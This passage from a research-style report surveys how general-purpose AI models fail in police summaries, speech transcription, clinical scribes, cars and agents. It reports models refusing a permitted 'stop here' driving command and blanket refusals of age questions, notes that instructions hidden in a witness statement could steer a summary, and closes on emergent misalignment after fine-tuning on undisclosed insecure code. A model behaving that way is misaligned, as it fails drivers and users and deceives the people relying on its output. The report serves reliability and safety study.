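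Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a hypothetical AI system at an AI company and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. He also describes a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it suggests the method can be worth the engineers' time.

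*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to safety-analysis tools built around language models. The hazards it found include an unlogged call to the model, outputs attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These hazards come from the software and procedures around the model, so they don't depend on how many other tasks the model can do.

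The method gives no failure rates, so it cannot show whether a model omits a child from one report in ten or one in 10,000. It also has to start from a particular use, so analysts could not draw the diagram for a chat window in which officers may ask for anything.

### A model that only summarises incident reports

Relins and Birks doubt that an organisation can avoid the problem by restricting a general-purpose model to one task. They think the model keeps its failure modes however narrow the product looks. They would treat a whole software pipeline as general-purpose if any step used such a model.

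Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, agree that a product built around a language model keeps the model's general weaknesses, which they describe as "huge numbers of individually rare defects". If so, engineers will learn slowly from use, because each defect can stay hidden for a long time. But they think a specific purpose lets engineers identify the possible harms and work out how dependable the product has to be. They recommend that engineers treat the model as untrusted and check its output from outside, preferably with conventional software. If only another AI model can do the checking, it should differ from the first and be demonstrably more reliable.

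Suppose a police force restricts a model to summarising incident reports. The force can then describe the model's usage profile, including how long the reports are and how many involve a child. It can also list the facts that every summary must include if they appear in the report, such as a child at the scene, a weapon or an injury. Reviewers mark these facts in a sample of reports and check whether the summaries contain them.

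Suppose a police force checks 400 of a model's report summaries and finds 12 that leave out a child mentioned in the report. That is 3% of all the summaries, but if only 60 of the reports mentioned a child, the model left the child out of 20% of those. The force could not have calculated either figure for "police work" in general.

The force can also set a standard, such as 95% confidence that the model leaves out the child in fewer than one in 1,000 reports that mention one. To show this, reviewers would need about 3,000 such reports with no omissions. If 60 in 400 reports mention a child, they would have to collect about 20,000 reports, but check only the summaries of those that mention a child.

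Some failures remain difficult to count:

| Failure in a summary | What the force can measure |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a fact on the list | The share of such facts that are missing |
| Invents or changes a fact | The number of statements that the report does not support |
| Describes one ethnic group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" | How the wording changes when testers change only the person's ethnicity |
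| Leaves out a fact that nobody thought to list | Little, until someone notices the consequences |
| Emphasises the wrong things | How often reviewers object, though they may disagree |

Relins and Birks think bias in prose calls for careful reading rather than statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest probing for bias by changing one detail at a time. This lets testers quantify part of the problem, but it cannot reveal a bias they did not think to look for.

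Restricting a general-purpose model also leaves some failure modes that a narrow system would not have. The model follows written instructions, so a sentence in a witness statement could steer the summary. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a similar hazard, in which a tampered description steers the analysis. The old collect-call recogniser could misinterpret a caller's words, but those words could not change its task. On this point, Relins and Birks are right that a force has to know about the model as well as the product.

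Restricting a model to one task also doesn't fix how serious its errors are. The force might introduce the summaries to save paperwork, and a supervisor might later use them to decide which families to visit. The same omission would then matter far more, even though the model and its instructions hadn't changed.

A second program can catch many of the omissions. If it flags 90% of the summaries that leave out a child, the share that get through falls from 20% to 2%. If the second program is a similar model that does poorly on the same reports, it might flag only half, and 10% would get through. Searching the report for words such as "child", "son" and "daughter" would also miss some cases, but engineers could list the words the search does not cover.

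The two sides could settle part of their dispute by counting how often new types of error appear. If restriction works as Bloomfield and Rushby hope, most errors after some months should be of types that reviewers have already seen, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new type should fall. If the model has an almost endless supply of rare defects, the estimate will stay high even for this one task. Reviewers would have to define the types in advance for the comparison to be fair.

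The force could go further and replace the free-text summary with a form that has fields for whether a child was present, whether anyone had a weapon and so on. Each answer would be right or wrong, so the errors would be about as easy to count as a collect-call machine's, even though a general-purpose model fills in the form. But the form would leave out anything it has no field for, which is one reason forces want summaries.

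### Gathering evidence during a pause

Relins and Birks write that each deployment of a general-purpose model must generate its own evidence "under operational conditions". They also want police to stop operational use until that evidence exists. Taken literally, these demands leave police no way to collect the evidence.

When the four health systems in the sepsis study switched to Epic's new version, they kept the old one running without alerts so that the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. A police force could use the same method by letting officers write summaries as usual, running the model on the same reports and showing its output only to the reviewers. If the force handled 200 reports a day and 15% mentioned a child, it would collect the 3,000 such reports it needed in 100 days.

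A silent trial cannot show how people's behaviour changes once they rely on the model. Supervisors might stop reading the original reports, much as some drivers stopped watching the road. To find out, the force would eventually have to let some supervisors use the summaries. Relins and Birks fear that organisations will find it hard to give up a tool they have invested in. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, continued its automatic fraud findings for 15 months after a judge had blamed a "glitch" in the system. The force should therefore decide before the trial what error rate would end it, and have someone outside the force count the errors.

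## What happened when general models took over the same jobs

Comparing old and new systems in speech, payments and driving is harder than comparing two versions of Epic's sepsis tool, because companies often changed the job along with the model. A doctor who used to dictate a note may now let software listen to the whole consultation and write the note. Scrutiny has changed too. Nobody published a comparison of how the leading speech recognisers performed for speakers of different races until 2020, but outsiders were testing OpenAI's recogniser Whisper within seven months of its release. A system with a longer list of known failures may therefore fail in more ways, or may only have been examined by more people.

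### Sentences from silence

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, after training it on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. Its encoder turns sound into numbers, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on both the sound and the text so far. In training, the decoder learned which words tend to follow one another. Clear speech largely determines the text, but when there is no speech, only these learned patterns are left, and the decoder can produce a likely sentence that nobody said, which researchers call a hallucination.

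Whisper covers 99 languages, but its main job is still transcription, so it is a better test of broad training than of handling many tasks. It largely removed the failures that came from short word lists, such as the collect-call machine's trouble with "yes, please". In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that the large-v3 version got 3.5% of words wrong on English audiobooks and fewer than 15% of characters wrong in 35 of the 58 languages tested.

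Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured the new failure, invented text. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, through Whisper. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they ran each recording twice and checked by hand those whose two transcripts differed and contained too many words. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript also included invented text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second about sticks dipped in egg wash.

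Researchers found invented passages in Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that came out the same both times a recording was transcribed. Recordings of people with aphasia produced inventions more often than those of other speakers (1.7% against 1.2%) and had more time without a voice (41% against 15%). Pauses had also caused errors in NYNEX's recogniser in 1991, but it could only return the wrong city name, whereas Whisper returned fluent sentences that a reader might not question.

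When the researchers ran the 187 recordings again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain the drop, because a recording that failed in one of the spring runs had also failed in the other about 80% of the time. Koenecke and colleagues credit an update to Whisper in late November. Outsiders had found the failure about seven months after Whisper's release, and OpenAI's online service no longer failed on most of the known cases eight months after that. Five other companies' speech recognisers invented nothing on the same 187 recordings. But the researchers had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not reveal failures particular to the other systems.

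Anyone can also download Whisper, and downloaded copies still have the problem. Zolkepli reports about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper large-v3 a month. In his tests, the model produced words for 26 of 42 recordings of an empty room and for 97% of 600 pieces of music.

### One trigger and thousands of phrases

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on about 301,000 recordings without speech and got text from 40% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the false transcripts and "thanks for watching" a tenth, probably because Whisper was trained on captioned videos. But the 121,378 false transcripts contained 41,231 different texts, and all but 1,270 of these occurred only once.

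The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next false transcript will be a new text is therefore 39,961/121,378, or 33%, so a list of all the false phrases seen so far would still miss about a third of future failures. All of these failures have the same trigger, audio without speech, so a list of triggers would need only one entry to cover them.

Barański's group tested a countermeasure for each kind of list, using speech with other sounds before or after it. When a separate program removed the parts without speech before Whisper transcribed the audio, the word error rate fell from 105% to 8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.) Deleting known false phrases and repeated text from the transcripts instead cut it only to 17%. This second method also cut the measured hallucination rate to zero, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers had used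 the same phrase list to detect hallucinations. Using both methods cut the word error rate to 6.5%.

Removing the parts without speech works even against phrases that nobody has documented, so it makes sense here to count the single trigger as the failure mode rather than the thousands of phrases.

Catching a hallucination after the fact is harder. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested whether language models could spot Whisper's hallucinations. Their best score was 59% on a measure that combines how many hallucinations a detector finds with how many of its warnings are right. The score dropped to 33% when the models had no correct transcript to compare against, as is the case in ordinary use.

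Other researchers have tried to repair Whisper itself. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrained parts of the decoder on recordings without speech, and reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on such recordings with no loss of accuracy on speech. Two 2026 papers instead adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran, without retraining it: *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues) and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala). The second compared the signals for non-speech environmental sounds that produced text with the signals for those that did not, then subtracted the difference. With most of these repairs, Whisper loses some real speech.

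| Repair | Recordings without speech that produced text | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting signals (Aparin and colleagues) | 87% before, 27% after | Slightly more errors |
| Adjusting signals whenever speech seems doubtful (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 31% before, 4% after, on average | Discards 0.4% to 10% of speech recordings |
| A Malay version trained partly on recordings without speech (Zolkepli) | 17% on silence, against 62% for large-v3 | Recovers 41% of spoken test phrases, against 70% for large-v3 |
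| Training on audio without speech and on synthetic speech that contains the false phrases (Zolkepli) | 2% on silence | Recovers 83% of spoken test phrases |

The Malay version had learned to write less, whether or not anyone was speaking. It returned nothing for 58% of recordings in which someone repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli's own fix avoided this by adding computer-generated speech in which a voice actually says phrases such as "thank you for watching". The model with this fix still produced words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings without a voice.

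He also argues that developers' own training and testing methods hide the failure from them. Many train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the hallucinations, so the new recogniser is never trained on a recording whose correct transcript is empty. Test collections lack such recordings too. He found failures in 55% of clips from an uncut collection of YouTube audio, but in only 0.4% of clips from podcasts and videos already cut down to the speech. NYNEX's researchers had made the same mistake with their volunteers over thirty years earlier. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a comparison by the makers of one new recogniser, reports hallucination rates below 0.6% for most recent systems, but its test recordings contained speech or song, so the low rates may not hold for silence.

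### AI note-taking in clinics

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and sign. Unlike in Zhou's study of dictation, there is usually no transcriptionist to catch errors first.

Some failures of the narrow systems have persisted. Zhou's recogniser inserted a "no" before a diagnosis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scribe in England that dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so a patient was told of nerve damage the test had ruled out. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe at a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care").

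Other failures arise because a scribe selects what to include and how to word it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another note, a patient whose name was inaudible was called "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug.

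The researchers counted such errors by having one AI model search the 565 notes and propose candidates. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 most important candidates, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that survived appeared in 31% of the notes. Two clinicians checked separate samples and confirmed 32 of the 33 surviving errors they reviewed. They also reviewed 13 rejected candidates and judged all of them to be real errors, so the count is probably too low.

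The 31% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. On a sample of the same candidates, one model accepted 9% under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained an error. A change of standard could easily account for the difference between the 31% and the 64% of unedited dictated notes that had a significant error in Zhou's study, so the two figures don't show that scribes halved the problem. Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by one scribe's maker that found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of notes that doctors had written for the same visits.

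The types of error are more encouraging for building a catalogue. The researchers' software sorted most of the 618 errors into 17 groups, and 16 of these fitted categories already in the literature. The other group came from a single consultation, in which the clinician chose a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied. New broad types of error therefore seem to be rare for this one job, although the search favoured that result because 11 of its 12 passes looked for known types.

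Hospitals learn much less from ordinary use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 50,123 consultations at a large American hospital system. Doctors left written feedback on 467 of them, or fewer than 1%. Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote anything, and one of them supplied about a third of the comments. A group of complaints about sleep medicine came largely from one specialist, so it is weak evidence that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

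If 31% of those notes had contained an error, as in Fox's census, about 15,500 would have been faulty, with one comment for every 33 of them. The products and standards differ, so this is only a rough estimate of the gap between errors and comments. Many doctors presumably corrected the draft without commenting, which protects the patient but doesn't inform the maker unless it studies the edits.

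Active checking finds more errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which doctors assessed 356 of 7,545 notes for four types of error. Fox's group reports that these doctors found omissions in 18% of the notes, close to the 15% in its own census. Automated checking may not replace doctors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models were little better than chance at noticing omissions, since a missing fact leaves no text to examine.

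In England, where health services use 27 different AI scribes, patients are often the ones who notice errors. In Ontario, an auditor examined tests of 20 scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 had accuracy problems, although each test used only two simulated conversations. Nine made up information or treatments, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). A consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) replied that the tests dated from 2024 and that newer scribes were better. If he is right, the public learned of these failures only after the makers had replaced the products.

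### Guessing a child's age from speech

A general-purpose model that accepts audio can do jobs that once needed their own software. Some AI products estimate users' ages to decide which safeguards to apply, and young children tend to talk to them rather than type. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on recordings of 278 children under 13, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was no longer new. The models put the child over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of answers, depending on the model and the recordings. On one set of children aged 5 to 10, Gemini's estimates were off by 1.5 years on average, while guessing seven every time would have been off by 1.1.

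The researchers also ran into three failures that produced no error message. First, a software library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini. Gemini still returned confident age estimates, averaging 37 years for children with an average age of seven, and described their voices as mature and adult. The researchers spent months testing explanations such as background noise before they inspected the transmitted data and found the fault.

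The second failure came in May 2026, when OpenAI replaced one audio model with another during the study. The new model refused all 924 requests to say whether a child was over 13. A product that classifies the speaker as a child after a refusal would record no errors with this model, while one that classifies the speaker as an adult would get every child wrong.

The third was inconsistency. In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model judged the same child to be over 18 but not over 13. This one was fairly easy to counter. When the researchers counted a speaker as over 13 only if the yes-or-no answer and the estimated age agreed, the error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve tests.

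The garbled recordings were a fault in the product around the model, so a catalogue of Gemini's own failures would not have included them. A regression test would have caught the first two failures on the day they appeared. Engineers would only have needed to run a few recordings of children of known ages through the whole product after every change to the software or the model.

### Payment models

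Payment companies have built broader models that still work only on payments. In May 2025 Stripe, which handles card payments for online businesses, announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The model turns each payment into a list of numbers that other programs can use for several purposes, so engineers don't have to start from scratch for each kind of fraud. One use is detecting card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to see which still work. Stripe said its detection rate for these attacks on large customers rose from 59% to 97%.

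That figure comes from Stripe and counts only the attacks caught, not the genuine payments refused. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a new model catches 97% of frauds, up from 59%. Suppose it also refuses 2% of genuine payments, up from 1% (these refusal rates are invented). Out of a million payments, the new model would stop 380 more frauds and refuse 9,990 more genuine payments. Outsiders could download Whisper and test it, but they cannot download Stripe's model to check its refusal rate.

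Such a model is general only by the standards of fraud detection, and it cannot write a letter, for example. Customers still dispute the frauds it misses, and these disputes provide the same kind of corrections that earlier detectors relied on. Its makers are therefore in a much better position to learn from use than the makers of an AI scribe.

### Language models in cars

Several carmakers have added language models to their voice assistants, and researchers have tried letting these models operate the car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source system called Talk2Drive. Whisper transcribes what the driver says, a language model chooses a script, and the script controls the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models and found three kinds of hazard.

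One failure was refusal. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, replied that it could not assist. The three newer models chose to stop. Conventional cruise control has many faults, but it cannot refuse a request in this way.

Another was delay, which ISO 21448 already covers. Three of the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds from speech to action. At 60 mph, a car travels about 160 to 320 feet in that time. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, once took 105 seconds.

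The last was mishearing. In one run, Whisper returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a script for changing to the left lane. In another, Whisper transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as the single word "you", which is also one of its most common outputs when nobody is speaking. The car would have correctly stopped, but not because of anything the driver said. The Lannion information line rejected doubtful input in 1990. Talk2Drive had no similar check, though one could have made it ask the driver to repeat the command.

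The test was meant to show that these failures can happen, and 30 commands per model are too few to measure how often they do. The models agreed with a simple set of keyword rules on 57% to 70% of commands, but this is not an accuracy rate, because the rules could be wrong. For example, the rules responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes.

In the desk study *DriveSafe*, Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026) listed 129 risks for driving assistants under technical, business, societal and ethical headings. They wrote an unsafe request for each risk and measured how often six older models refused. Refusal rates on the technical risks ranged from 19% to 58%. The samples were small. The rates for societal risks are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that group had only seven requests.

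In this test a refusal counted as a success, whereas in the Talk2Drive test it was a hazard. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often could also make it more likely to refuse an order to stop. Engineers would have to run both kinds of test after every change, and they could start with the list of 129 risks. The list doesn't show how often each risk occurs, because it did not come from systems in use.

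Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, could give a car a better understanding of unusual scenes. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a review by Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), cites a study that found such models good at interpreting a scene but weak at judging space and planning far ahead. Wu and colleagues warn that a model might hallucinate an object and brake or swerve to avoid it. Engineers could trace much of early radar's needless braking to objects such as bridges, but a hallucinated object may have no such trigger to record. Wu's group found two papers with both "autonomous driving" and "hallucination" in the title when it searched a large index of computer science papers.

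## Experiments on whether the failures of general models can be predicted

Engineers who knew that early automotive radar systems braked for bridges could test the next system on a bridge, because the same trigger kept causing the same failure. A catalogue of a model's failures is of little use unless past failures help predict future ones. Experiments can test this more directly than field records can, because researchers know the right answers, can repeat a task as often as they like, and can give two versions of a model the same questions.

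### What people expect a model to get right

People decide what to ask a model partly by guessing what it can do. This works fairly well with other people, since someone who can solve an equation can almost certainly add two numbers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether it also works with language models. They gave five kinds of task to 32 models from 2020 to 2023: sums, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical jobs such as changing a timetable. They worded each task in 15 ways and asked people how hard the questions looked.

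The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, but there was almost no level of difficulty at which they were reliably right. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

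The failures also became harder to notice. Early models often produced nothing that resembled an answer, whereas later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to judge the models' output often accepted wrong answers. The risk of this was low only for easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. The first condition for learning from use is that someone notices the failure, and on the other tasks people often would not have.

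Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. When the pairs of questions were chosen at random, most people kept their original estimates. A small language model could learn to predict the patterns in the revisions people did make.

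The researchers used that small model's predictions as a stand-in for people's expectations and compared them with the real answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, but came last for a user who wanted 99% confidence. The ranking at 99% is weak evidence, since the scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, but GPT-4 no longer had a clear lead. One good answer could make people too sure of the next. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle and failed on another with almost the same wording.

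How people use a general-purpose model depends on what they believe about it. Someone pleased with a model's arithmetic may start giving it calculus problems. A better model can therefore fail more often in use than a worse one if people trust it with questions it cannot answer.

The models in both experiments are now obsolete, so their mistakes in simple sums are no guide to the mistakes of current models. The way people predict AI performance may change more slowly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another. They predicted well for humans but poorly for language models.

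Experts' ratings seem to predict models' failures better than the models' own ratings do. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and asked human experts to rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated easier and more feasible, while the models' own ratings predicted their accuracy poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not.

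### Rating tasks by the abilities they need

A subject label such as "medicine" or "mathematics" is a poor basis for predicting where a model will fail. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model could predict one fact about the people in a dataset well and another fact about the same people badly. An organisation that tested the model on only one of those facts would learn little about how well it predicts the other.

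In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to find a better basis for predicting failures by writing 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

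Next, 15 models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, so abilities and demands are in the same units. One small DeepSeek model scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have demands between 0 and 2 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of the set right. Questions in the hard version of the OlymMATH test have demands of about 4 or 5, and the model got 13.3% of them right. An average over all mathematics questions would not have shown this difference.

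The researchers trained a statistical program on the ratings and each model's past results to predict individual answers. They measured its performance by the area under the curve, as in the tests of Epic's sepsis tool. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the hardest test, they left entire benchmarks (published sets of test questions) out of the training data, so the program had to predict results on material unlike what it was trained on. The figures for single models come from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), the preprint of the same study.

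| Questions to predict | Average over models | GPT-4o | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The drop was largest for models that reason at length before answering, such as o1. The researchers blame the data, which contained few questions hard enough to make the best models fail and did not cover many combinations of demands. The two programs that worked from the text of the questions did worse on new benchmarks, with one scoring 0.69 and the other 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

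By a rough calculation, the fall means that someone checking o1's work would miss more errors. o1 got about 16% of all the questions wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks the 20% of answers to which the program gives the highest risk scores, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The reviewer would find about 62% of the errors on familiar tasks, but only about 41% on new benchmarks. Checking a random 20% of answers would find 20% of the errors on average.

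The program was better at forecasting overall success rates. Even on new benchmarks, its predicted chances of success differed from the actual rates by only about four percentage points on average. So it could help an organisation decide whether a model is good enough for a job, though it would miss many of the individual answers that need checking.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, about the method it helped develop, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions of how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be the area under the curve of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

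These results bear on whether the number of failure modes grows with the number of tasks. If 18 scales can predict much of a model's success on 63 tasks, many failures on different tasks have common causes, and experience with one task is useful for another. The drop on new benchmarks suggests that other causes are specific to certain material. The scales also predict only whether an answer will be wrong, while a catalogue has to distinguish between kinds of error, such as omitting a child from a summary and inventing an injury.

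### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. It can succeed at a task and then fail when it tries the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the tools fail.

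Their measure of consistency starts from the share of runs $p_t$ in which an agent succeeds at task $t$. For $T$ tasks, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both have an overall success rate of 80%. One always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and never at the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in four runs out of five at every task, so its consistency is 0.36. An operator can list the tasks that the first agent fails and give them to a person, but a list wouldn't help with the second agent because it can fail at any task.

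Consistency was low for all 15 models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. An overall score combining consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agents judged their own success rose only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy improved a great deal. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks may allow a wider range of failure modes, but they accept that the difference could have other causes, such as difficulty.

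Some parts of reliability did improve. Recent models' reported confidence was closer to their real success rate, and they broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an airline could catch by having conventional software check every payment. The agents handled broken tools well, but some still failed when the researchers reworded an instruction. On GAIA, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

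Two tests are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each. The overall score also depends on which measures they chose to average. But other experiments found similar instability. In *Beyond accuracy*, 12 models each did an assessment task in medical education three times. Several made no mistakes on the runs they finished but failed completely on another. Someone who had tried those models only once might have ranked them among the best.

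Some unstable behaviour still has a pattern. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models could follow instructions about how many words to write. GPT-5 succeeded 96% of the time, but scored 88% on a stricter measure that required success on all ten slightly different versions of an instruction. The smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. If failures were independent across versions, the stricter scores would be about 66% and 16%. The higher real scores suggest that failures are concentrated in certain instructions, just as the errors of NYNEX's digit recogniser were concentrated in certain calls.

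The prospects for predicting failures are worse on long tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* divides a model's errors into a systematic part, which recurs from run to run, and a random part. It defines incoherence as the random part's share of the total. Incoherence grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model that the researchers tested. Larger models were sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones.

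Random failures weaken regression tests. If an agent fails a task in one run out of five, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time. Engineers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They would also need many runs after a repair, because a few successes could be luck.

### Failures that many models share

If models from different companies make the same mistakes, one catalogue can cover them all. But then customers gain less protection from switching to another company's model or using one model to check another.

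Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

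Some of this agreement may be harmless. A wrong answer can be plausible enough that both people and models choose it. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors, and such mistakes can be common. Rabanser's group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Failures that models share are quicker to catalogue because, as with faults that tasks share, people can find them while using any one model. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models were almost always right, but that different model families made identical errors on the hardest questions. The errors were concentrated in probability calculations and in areas where scientific knowledge was changing. A genetics clinic could therefore write one rule for all five models, such as having a person redo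 every risk calculation.

Shared mistakes make it less reliable to use one model to check another. Suppose a clinic puts each question to two models and investigates only when they disagree. If the models give the same wrong answer as often as the average pair in Kim's first collection, the clinic will miss 60% of the cases in which both are wrong. When Kim's group used some models to grade others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. Error counts that rely on AI reviewers, such as the census of clinical notes by Fox's group, may be too low for the same reason.

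People can also be harmed when every available system fails them. All five speech recognisers in Koenecke's 2020 study made more errors for Black speakers, so changing supplier would not have closed the gap. Kim's group simulated a similar problem in hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$).

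The comparison may overstate the harm. Twenty perfect judges would all choose the same quarter of the applicants, and the other three quarters would get no interview. Some of the applicants whom every model rejected may have been unsuited to the job, so to measure the harm, researchers would have to count only the suitable ones.

### Side effects of training and updates

Developers often correct a model by training it further, but they can learn from its use only if this training leaves its other behaviour unchanged. Emergent misalignment is a case in which further training changed unrelated behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user about them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A model trained on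 examples in which users asked for insecure code for a lesson showed no such change.

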